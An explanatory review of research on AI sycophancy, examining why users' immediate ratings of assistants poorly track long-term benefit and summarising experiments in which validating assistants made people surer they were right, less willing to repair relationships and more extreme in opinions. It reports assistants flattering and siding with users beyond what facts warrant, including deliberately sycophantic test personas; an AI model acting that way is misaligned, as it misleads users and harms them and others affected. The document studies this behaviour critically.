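# Users' immediate ratings of AI assistants and their long-term benefit

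## What do users' ratings measure, and what would count as long-term benefit?

The companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ask users, and sometimes paid raters, which answers they like. They use these ratings to choose between versions of a product and to train the underlying language models to produce more of what people are likely to prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Users usually give ratings during a conversation or straight after it, so a favourable rating shows immediate approval. Long-term benefit is what the conversation does for a person after it ends. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that current methods treat immediate approval as a reliable stand-in for long-term benefit, and so risk favouring instant gratification over people's welfare. The evidence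 on how often the two differ is mixed.

In an invented example, a woman tells an assistant that her sister missed their father's seventieth birthday, that she wrote an angry message about it in the family group chat, and that her sister has not replied since. She asks whether she was wrong, and the app shows her two answers. The validating answer says that anybody would feel hurt, that her sister let the family down, and that she should wait for an apology. The balanced answer says that she attacked her sister in front of everyone before finding out why her sister stayed away, that both of them are partly at fault, and that she should call her sister. She rates the validating answer six out of seven and the balanced answer four.

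Requests like hers are common. Cheng (2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of the respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice, and notes that people who seek such advice often hope for an outside view. The woman's two scores honestly reflect that one answer comforted her and the other stung. But she gave them before she had called or waited, and before she knew why her sister stayed away.

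### The signals companies collect

An approval signal is any record of a user's immediate approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the signals the company looks at when it tests a new model with a small number of users: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. In this kind of trial, called an A/B test, users randomly get one of two versions and the company compares how they behave. Some services also ask for a score at the end of a chat.

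A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes little effort and applies to a single answer. Many users never give either, so the ratings come from people who felt strongly. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user may give one for a correct answer, a kind one or a funny one.

Asking a user to choose between two answers avoids the problem that some people rate more generously than others, since the same person judges both. But the choice only ranks the answers, so one of two bad answers still wins. If neither answer had mentioned that the sister might be ill, the woman's choice would not have shown the omission.

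A score given at the end of a chat covers the whole conversation, including whether the user made progress. But the company can't tell from one score which of twenty answers led to it, and users who gave up halfway may never be asked for a rating.

Unlike the other measures, return visits show what people do days or weeks later. They are usually measured by retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. But people come back for different reasons. The woman might return because the advice worked, because it felt good, or because she has now fallen out with her sister and has one fewer person to ask. If the advice settled the matter, she may have no reason to return. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for assistants that serve people's well-being, makes the same point about revenue and retention targets, which reward continued use even where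 less use would be better.

### The parts of long-term benefit

Anderson and colleagues look at effects that can appear days or weeks after a conversation, such as reduced regret, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Denton and colleagues use four broader categories: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. Five parts of long-term benefit matter most for judging an assistant, and they differ in who could check them.

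Accuracy is the simplest measure of benefit. The woman now believes that her sister was careless, and that is true or false however she feels about it. The next measure is the quality of her decisions, such as whether she waits or phones. To be fair, we should judge a decision by what she could have known when she made it, since a sensible phone call can still end in shouting.

Skills are what a person can still do without the assistant. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also report that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can raise a person's confidence in the real one, so an assistant can strengthen or weaken a person's skills.

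Answers about a relationship also affect the other person in it. The sister never saw or rated the two answers, but much of their effect falls on her.

Regret is the one part that the user herself is the authority on, but low regret doesn't always mean that she made a good decision. She may never have found out that it was a bad one. If the woman and her sister stop speaking and the woman blames only her sister, she will feel no regret despite the estrangement.

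These parts can conflict, since a truer picture of her sister might end the relationship. Neither paper gives a formula for weighing them. Anderson and colleagues decline to commit to a single philosophical account of well-being, and Denton and colleagues stress that standards of well-being differ between cultures. Any claim of benefit also needs a comparison, because an answer could leave the woman better off than no answer would, but worse off than talking to a frank friend would.

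Even her own opinion of the answer can take three forms. Her experienced judgment is how the answer struck her as she read it. Her remembered judgment is what she would report a month later, when she may mainly remember that somebody was kind to her on a bad evening. Her reflective judgment is what she would approve of if she were calm and knew the relevant facts, including her sister's reasons. Anderson and colleagues give examples of feeling and considered judgment differing. A woman in labour can be in great pain and extremely happy, an athlete can feel awful in the gym and proud of a personal record, and a person can enjoy scrolling through social media while knowing it does them no good. Her remembered judgment may be no more reflective than her first rating, because a fond memory of the validating answer may rest on the same ignorance as the six points did.

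### When a rating is good evidence

Ratings can still be useful. A programmer who asks for a short script can run it before rating it, so her thumbs-up reflects a result she has seen. Despite their criticism, Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding, summarization and retrieval.

However, how well a response can be checked depends on the user as much as on the task. A bilingual reader can rate a translation well, but someone who speaks only one of the two languages is rating how fluent it sounds. Code that runs today may contain a security hole that nobody notices until next year, and a thumbs-up given today reflects only that the code ran.

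Ratings become weaker evidence when the result comes late, when nobody can trace it to the answer, or when it affects someone other than the person rating. The quarrel has all three problems. Tracing is the least obvious one. Denton and colleagues point out that many other personal, social and environmental influences act on people who use AI, so even a careful study that follows them for months has trouble tying an outcome to a particular model behaviour.

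*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how people judge AI advice they cannot check, using 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared several models' answers, and some put the advice to a forum before acting. Others acted only on the advice's lawyer-like form and the reassurance it gave them. People who write about their legal troubles on Reddit are not representative of the public, so the study is better evidence that this happens than of how often. An older experiment on health questions, *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), found that users' expressed trust correlated only weakly with the results of accepting the advice, and that the correlation was weaker when the advice was more plausible. The experiment predates current models, but its findings suggest that expressed trust is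 a poor measure of results.

Economists call services like these credence goods, which a buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding to an older classification of search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which she can judge once she has tried them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives repairs, medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city as examples. A driver can tell that her car runs again, but only the mechanic who diagnosed it can tell whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, remark that the customer still worries after the repair is done and the bill is settled.

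*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea to the billing of paid language-model services, where customers have trouble verifying what they pay for. Extending it to advice is an analogy that needs adjusting. Unlike a mechanic, who can look under the bonnet, the assistant has heard only one sister's account and does not know who was in the wrong. It also has no repair bill to inflate. But the woman's position is much like a customer's. She can judge the manner of the advice but not whether it was the advice she needed, so her rating can reflect only the manner.

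Suppose that users rate 100 conversations on a seven-point scale. Ninety have checkable results, such as code or summaries of a text the user has read, and ten ask for advice. A company tests a new version that does exactly as well on the ninety and scores 0.6 points higher on the ten. This raises the overall average by 0.06 points (10 × 0.6 / 100), and the company counts the A/B test as a win. A company with many users can easily detect a gain this small. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, about 4,400 ratings per version give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Any harm from the new answers would occur in the ten advice conversations, where ratings rose.

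The average can rise even if most ratings fall. If the new version had also lost 0.05 points on each of the other ninety, the total would still have risen by 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 points, and the average by 0.015. Conversely, a version that told the ten users something unwelcome, and lost 0.6 points each time, would need to gain nearly 0.07 on each of the other ninety to break even. The company could split the average by type of conversation to find where the gain arose, but it still would not know whether the ten users had received better advice or more pleasant advice, because either would raise the score. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when the users who tried an update liked it, but the company began withdrawing it within days of its release because the model had become too agreeable.

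### Agreement, flattery, warmth and overconfidence

The usual word for that eagerness is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering users more than the facts or the situation warrant. Researchers use the word for different behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's checkable error, while one dealt with a model quietly lowering its standards to suit the user's supposed ability. The results depend on which behaviour is tested. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users dispute facts, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and indirectness in personal advice. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current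 systems, but the experts were divided over softened feedback and a deferential tone.

Whether agreement is sycophantic depends on what the model would otherwise have answered. If a user claims that a sum comes to 5 when it comes to 6, a "yes" is sycophantic under the definition in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025). If the sum did come to 5, the same "yes" would be genuine agreement. Opinions have no correct answer to check against, so *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's verdicts on two accounts of the same quarrel, one in the user's words and one in a neutral third person. The comparison shows whether the model judges the user more mildly when she tells the story. On the paper's scale, 0.5 means that the telling makes no difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between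 0.47 and 0.50, and the older open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The user's telling therefore made little difference to the recent models' verdicts, though the paper cautions that this is only one kind of pressure.

Flattery is excessive praise of the user or her work, and an assistant can flatter without changing its position. For example, it can correct every error in an essay and still call the essay brilliant. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Praise* that most excessive praise is for what the user has produced.

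Warmth is the one that critics most easily confuse with the others. Isley and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would rate as bad. The model can acknowledge why she likes it and still point out serious flaws, or it can abandon its assessment and call the poem excellent. Both replies are warm, but only the second is sycophantic. To isolate the effect of warmth, they took replies that told people on a Reddit advice forum they were in the wrong, and had models rewrite them to engage more with the person's point of view while keeping the verdict. They showed both versions to 200 participants. Human replies scored 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale after rewriting, while AI replies, which were warmer to begin with, gained only 0.13.

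That complicates the case of the two sisters. The balanced answer was blunter as well as less flattering to the woman, so some of the two-point gap may be due to its bluntness. Kinder wording could close that part of the gap without making the answer less honest. How large that part is remains unclear, because the participants were rating replies to strangers' quarrels, and a person who has just learnt that she was in the wrong may appreciate kinder wording less. Warmth and deference also tend to occur together unless someone takes care to separate them. When Isley and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score on the quarrel test rose from 0.47 to 0.56, a shift towards siding with the user. When they had it form its judgment first and soften the wording afterwards, the score was 0.48.

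Comforting a user can itself do harm. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user angry enough with a colleague to scream, and an assistant that replies that anyone would be just as angry. The paper classes this reply as affective sycophancy because it feeds the anger, even though it endorses no false belief. Others would call it sympathy, and the experts' disagreement over tone is largely about cases like this. Users don't welcome everything called sycophancy, either. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people associate an assistant's excitement with good qualities, but not its obsequiousness.

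Finally, overconfidence means stating something with more certainty than the evidence supports. An assistant can be overconfident even when the user has expressed no opinion. It is overconfident if it firmly and wrongly tells the woman that her sister must be hiding something, or that she herself is entirely to blame for the quarrel, though the second claim would not be sycophantic. Sycophancy and overconfidence often appear in the same sentence. For example, "you did nothing wrong" takes her side and claims more certainty than the assistant has.

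Experiments on sycophancy therefore have to hold the other qualities constant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave a sycophantic assistant and a neutral one identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The sycophantic assistant actively supported the participant's views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without siding with or against the participant.

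## What happens when an assistant takes the user's side in a personal matter?

When an assistant takes the user's side in a quarrel, it can affect how she judges her own part in it, whether she tries to mend things, and how satisfying she finds other people's company. The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They measured how often language models endorse what users have done, then ran three experiments on how this endorsement changes people's view of a conflict and of the assistant.

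### How often models endorse what users have done

Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 texts to 11 models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Of these, 3,027 were requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. The team used only posts where readers had decided against the poster. The other 6,560 texts mentioned something harmful or dishonest, such as a plan to lie about having mailed some documents. The main measure was the share of answers that endorsed the person's action, among those that took an explicit position on it.

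The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated as "49 percent more likely than a human". This usual wording makes the result sound smaller than it is. On advice requests, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, so a 49% increase would put the models at about 58%. The models averaged about 87%, which is about 48 percentage points higher than the human rate and 2.2 times as high. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the counts for each model in a preprint with the same title as the paper, and the shares run from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek. The Decoder, a technology news site, correctly described the gap as 38 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model.

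However, these shares leave out most of the answers. Between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests, and 68% of the human ones, neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. Cheng and colleagues had a good reason to drop these answers, because two annotators agreed only 49% of the time when they sorted answers into four categories, including implicit endorsement and neutrality, but 84% of the time when they only had to separate explicit endorsement from explicit non-endorsement. If we count every answer, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user's action in 39% of its replies and humans did so in 12%, while Mistral-7B and Qwen no longer differ clearly from humans. Much of the difference arises because models seldom object. GPT-4o explicitly withheld its endorsement in 2% of all its answers and GPT-5 in 4%, compared with 19% for humans.

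Of the 3,027 human answers, 2,988 were popular replies on Reddit forums, and professional advice columnists wrote the other 39. Replies that win votes from strangers may be blunter than a sensible friend's advice. The researchers acknowledge that the human answers probably reflect prevailing American norms.

Models sided with the poster in 51% of the r/AmITheAsshole cases, compared with 0% for humans, but the human rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the poster about 50% of the time. To tell whether the models lean towards the poster, we would need to know how often they condemn posters whom readers cleared. The researchers acknowledge that the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, but they report that the result holds when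 paid online workers judge the posts instead. For the statements about harmful acts, which have no human comparison, the models' endorsement rate averaged 47% and ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

The team tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and all of them are now old. Newer models barely favoured the user in Isley and colleagues' quarrel test. That test is narrower, since a model could pass it and still be too gentle with everybody, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 2025 rates still hold.

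### Being told that you were right

The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. Cheng and colleagues preregistered them, filing their planned analyses before collecting the data. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. In one conflict, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read either GPT-4o's reply, which said they were not in the wrong, or a reply that followed the Reddit readers' judgment that they were. One of these experiments also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

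The 800 participants in the third experiment each discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions were polite and empathic, and neither suggested an apology unless the participant asked about one. To check that the sycophantic version was realistic, the researchers gave the same conversations to the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed people's actions at rates similar to that version's.

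The table shows the estimated differences between people whose assistant took their side and people whose assistant told them they were wrong. Nearly all the scales ran from 1 to 7, but the two trust scales started at 0.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
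| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who were told they were right became surer of it and less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also liked and trusted the adviser more. A warm tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things. People rated a reply more highly when they believed a human had written it, but it changed their view of the conflict about as much when they believed an AI had.

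In the experiment that varied the stated author, sycophancy had a stronger effect on the conviction and willingness to repair of people who saw the adviser as objective. People did not seem to see the sycophantic assistant as less objective than the critical one. In comments written afterwards, 7% of those with the sycophantic assistant and 8% of those with the critical one described it as fair or unbiased, according to the preprint, and the difference was not significant. Fewer than 10% of the sycophantic assistant's messages mentioned how the other person might see things, which gave people less reason to think about anybody else.

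These differences depend on the critical assistant as much as on the sycophantic one. Judging from the published figures, people in the live chat rated how right they had been at about 5.2 after talking to the sycophantic assistant and about 4.2 after the critical one, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. Because they gave ratings only after the conversation, we can't tell whether the sycophantic assistant raised their ratings, the critical one lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral assistant as a limitation, and report that people often took neutral replies as a sign that they had done nothing wrong.

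The change is also harder to call a distortion in the live chat than in the imagined conflicts. The researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous situations, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, where a reasonable person could defend either side. No outsider had judged who was at fault, and the critical assistant condemned people whatever they had done, so some of the participants who felt less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had at least found the poster at fault, but the participants had no stake in the outcome.

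### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues included the neutral comparison that those experiments lacked. Cheng and Lee also co-wrote this paper, which reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. The underlying model was again GPT-4o. Because language models tend to agree with users even without instructions to do so, the team used a second model to remove any validating phrases from the neutral assistant's replies.

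The shorter studies show why a sycophantic assistant might compete with friends. When discussing a personal problem, people said they wanted understanding and reassurance far more from somebody close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. Yet after a single conversation, people rated the sycophantic assistant well above the neutral one for understanding and reassurance, and no higher for practical advice. In another study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two assistants and then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

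Ibrahim and colleagues then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. They randomly gave each participant a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned the user's views, or no assistant. Participants with an assistant held 12 conversations about personal topics. The researchers chose topics where encouragement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep. These topics would probably come up less often for people who use an assistant for a mixture of everyday matters.

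Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew over the three weeks, although neither assistant remembered earlier conversations. Users of the neutral assistant also felt more understood over time, so part of the increase comes from use alone. Similarly, in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days, and their sense of closeness to it depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it knew anything about them.

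People who used the sycophantic assistant also became relatively more inclined to take personal problems to it. Most people still preferred to ask friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than with the neutral assistant. The effect size (d), which is the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations, was 0.19. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

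The paper's title comes from its result on satisfaction with real-world social life. People with the sycophantic assistant averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one (d = 0.20). The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main outcomes. They suggest that people compare how well the assistant understands them with how well other people do. Participants felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this smaller gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The analysis is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers randomized which assistant people used but not how understood they felt.

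People with the sycophantic assistant spent about as much time with others, and felt about as well understood by them, as people with the neutral assistant. They were no less intellectually humble and did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, though they showed a weak tendency to do so against people they knew. Their mood over the three weeks did not differ measurably either. Of the four primary outcomes the researchers named before the trial, only the inclination to seek advice from the assistant changed.

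### Flattery without blame

In a footnote, Ibrahim and colleagues describe an additional study of 1,099 people that seems to conflict with the *Science* paper. They suspected that a sycophantic assistant might make people less satisfied with their relationships by turning them against the people they had quarrelled with. They tested this with conflict scenarios and a single conversation. The sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral assistant did.

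The most likely explanation is the comparison group. The *Science* experiments compared a flattering assistant with one that told people they had behaved badly, and such criticism may well make people reconsider. If much of the difference between the two came from the criticism, it would be smaller with a neutral assistant in place of the critical one. Cheng and colleagues' remark about neutral replies fits this explanation. If people hear reassurance in a reply that doesn't criticise them, a neutral assistant already leaves them feeling justified, and open support adds little. Removing the validating phrases would reduce this effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, but probably not eliminate it.

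The two teams also asked different questions, and a person can feel more justified without thinking worse of the other party. For example, the woman who wrote the angry message could decide that it was fair and still believe that her sister had a good reason to miss the birthday. She would then score higher on being right but no higher on blame. Both explanations may be true. To separate them, researchers would need to ask Cheng and colleagues' questions of people who had used a sycophantic, neutral or critical assistant in the same experiment.

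If flattery itself makes people unwilling to repair their relationships, assistants would only need to stop flattering them. But if the critical assistant caused most of the difference, an impartial assistant would have little effect, and only one that pointed out users' faults would get more of them to apologise. Many users would not welcome this criticism, and it would be wrong whenever the user was not at fault.

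### Which assistant people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 500 participants to have a short conversation about a personal situation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of the participants, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. The order of the conversations made no difference.

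People who chose the assistant that took their side were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective. So at least some users can tell the difference between feeling understood and getting good advice, and many prefer to continue with the assistant that makes them feel understood.

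The preference can still be reasonable, since someone may want sympathy tonight and advice next week. 45.4% of participants chose one of the other two assistants, even though conversations lasted only three turns and the sycophantic assistant was good at quickly making people feel understood. A company that saw only the overall vote would still pick the sycophantic version.

### Following advice without feeling better

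A validating answer can harm people, and a good answer can help them, only if they act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied what people did after a conversation, in a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

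Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. People were not much more cautious with serious matters, as 62% of those who described their problem as very severe said they had followed the advice.

The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and similar matters into one score. People who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower immediately after the conversation than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Following advice may be good for people whatever its subject, or people who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice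 and feel better.

These findings concern ordinary personal advice, because Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how sycophantic the assistant was. They had a model grade the conversations for sycophancy afterwards, and the overall grade was not clearly related to whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis that broke the grade down, people whose assistant had flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. People who found the advice surprising were also more likely to follow it, and an assistant that only repeats the user's own view is unlikely to surprise them. Neither pattern establishes a cause, since people shape their own conversations and those who seek flattery may differ in other ways.

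Because everybody talked to an AI, the trial can show that advice about a personal problem was no better for well-being than a chat about hobbies, but not whether either was better than no conversation. A well-being score may also miss the advice's intended benefit. Somebody who has a difficult talk with her manager may be better off in a year but no happier after three weeks. Finally, the researchers filtered out harmful replies, about 0.09% of all messages, before anybody saw them, so the assistant was slightly safer than the one the public used.

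### How large the effects are and how the researchers measured them

Cheng and colleagues report differences in scale points, which can be roughly converted to effect sizes using their confidence intervals. In the live chat, participants' conviction that they were right rose by about 0.6 (Cohen's d). Rated quality, trust and intention to return each rose by about 0.3, and willingness to repair the relationship fell by a little over 0.25. In the first experiment with imagined conflicts, the effects were much larger, at about 1.3 for conviction and 0.85 for repair. The effects may have been smaller in the live chat because people already have firm opinions about their own quarrels, or because the imagined conflicts were clearer cases.

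The sycophantic assistant's effects on people's relationships, compared with a neutral assistant's, were around d = 0.2 after three weeks. If satisfaction follows a bell curve in both groups, this means that a randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would be more satisfied with her social life than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time, instead of 50%. That difference would be hard to notice in any one person. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. This is true if the effect lasts, but the researchers do not know whether it would have grown or levelled off after the trial ended.

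In these experiments, an assistant that takes the user's side reliably gains approval, while the harm to the user ranges from moderate to undetectable depending on the outcome and the comparison. People rated the sycophantic assistant higher than a critical one in all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and found it more helpful than a neutral one throughout the three-week trial. The evidence of harm is strongest for judgments people made right after talking with an assistant that either approved or condemned. It is weaker for satisfaction with other people, and there is none for time spent with them or for mood.

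Almost all of these outcomes are self-reported, including social satisfaction, time spent with others and following advice. The willingness to apologise and the intention to return are only plans. The willingness may not have led to an apology, because the conflicts in the live chat were in the past and some may have ended long before. Participants may have said they followed advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. Even among people who had chatted about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed advice, which suggests that people say yes to this question rather easily. Participants made a real choice between three assistants, but they didn't have to use the one they picked.

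The closest measure of behaviour in the *Science* paper is a message that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined conflict. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. This is a large difference, and it agrees with the participants' ratings. But the recipients were fictional, so the messages had no consequences for the participants. It is still unknown whether a real recipient would have received fewer apologies, because all three teams collected outcomes only from the people who had used the assistant.

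## Does an agreeable assistant distort opinions and decisions?

People also ask assistants about politics, money and their own writing, where an agreeable assistant might push them further into a view they already hold or encourage a bad choice. Three teams have tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. In another, a mildly sycophantic assistant brought people's choices closer together. The third team found that which assistant people used made little difference to what they ended up thinking or writing.

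### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave some people the model without special instructions, others a version told to validate their view, and others a version told to question it and open them to other perspectives. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs, which showed how much attitudes move without any discussion of gun control.

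*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the model without instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

These shifts are small and followed one short chat, and the paper had not yet passed peer review when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026. But the second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three more topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare), and the combined results show shifts in the same direction.

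The third experiment tested which features of a sycophantic chatbot change people's attitudes. The team gave 1,183 people GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and split both the sycophantic and the disagreeing chatbots into versions that offered facts and versions that only validated or only disagreed. When the chatbots offered facts, the sycophantic version left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing version did. Without facts there was no difference, so validation alone did little to change opinions. Someone who hears five new arguments for gun control and none against has learned something, but only from one side. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that such confirming evidence can make people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth.

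Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4-mini without persona instructions to more and less sycophantic versions of the same model. They created these versions with three personas, which are sets of instructions that change how a model converses. The objective persona instructed the model to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The soft-sycophantic persona instructed it to affirm the user first and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona instructed it never to tell users they were wrong, even when its knowledge contradicted them.

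Before involving any people, Naveed and Fain tested the personas on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a different answer. All four personas scored between 53% and 54% on general-knowledge questions asked without pressure, so the large differences in the table's first column come from giving in to the user rather than from knowing less.

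The other columns come from 200 people in the United States. Each person talked with one persona about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics.

| Persona | Correct after pressure (TruthfulQA) | Discussions where the opinion changed | Discussions where the opinion grew stronger | Discussions where confidence fell |
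|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The share of opinions that changed was nearly the same for every persona, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference. But this measure counts people who became more extreme together with people who became more moderate, so it can't detect polarization. The share of opinions that grew stronger is closer to what Rathje and colleagues measured. It was lowest with the objective persona, though the paper reports these shares only descriptively.

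People were also more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective persona than after talking to the baseline. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the two percentages, because the overall test across the four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. With about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed shifts as small as those in the gun-control experiment, which had about 270 people per group.

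### Thirty decisions and two emails

Opinions on gun control have no agreed correct answer, and participants in these experiments had nothing at stake in the opinions they gave. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied choices, most of them with real money at stake. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 people in the United States and gave each person ten of thirty tasks. They took the tasks from an earlier project so that they could not pick the ones most likely to produce a particular result. The tasks included dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, estimating somebody's tax bill, and deciding how much a firm should produce when demand was uncertain. In another task, participants had three dollars and could send any part of it to a stranger, who would receive double, with a 10% risk that the money would be lost.

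Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or a substantial amount. They were then randomly assigned to decide immediately, talk to a baseline model for about three minutes, or talk to a more sycophantic version. The baseline's instructions imitated the style of ChatGPT. The sycophantic version had the same instructions plus one to help the participant "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both conversations opened with a prepared message containing the participant's leaning.

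The baseline was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. They listed the considerations for and against each choice and had another model check which ones the assistant mentioned. On average, 62% of the considerations the baseline raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

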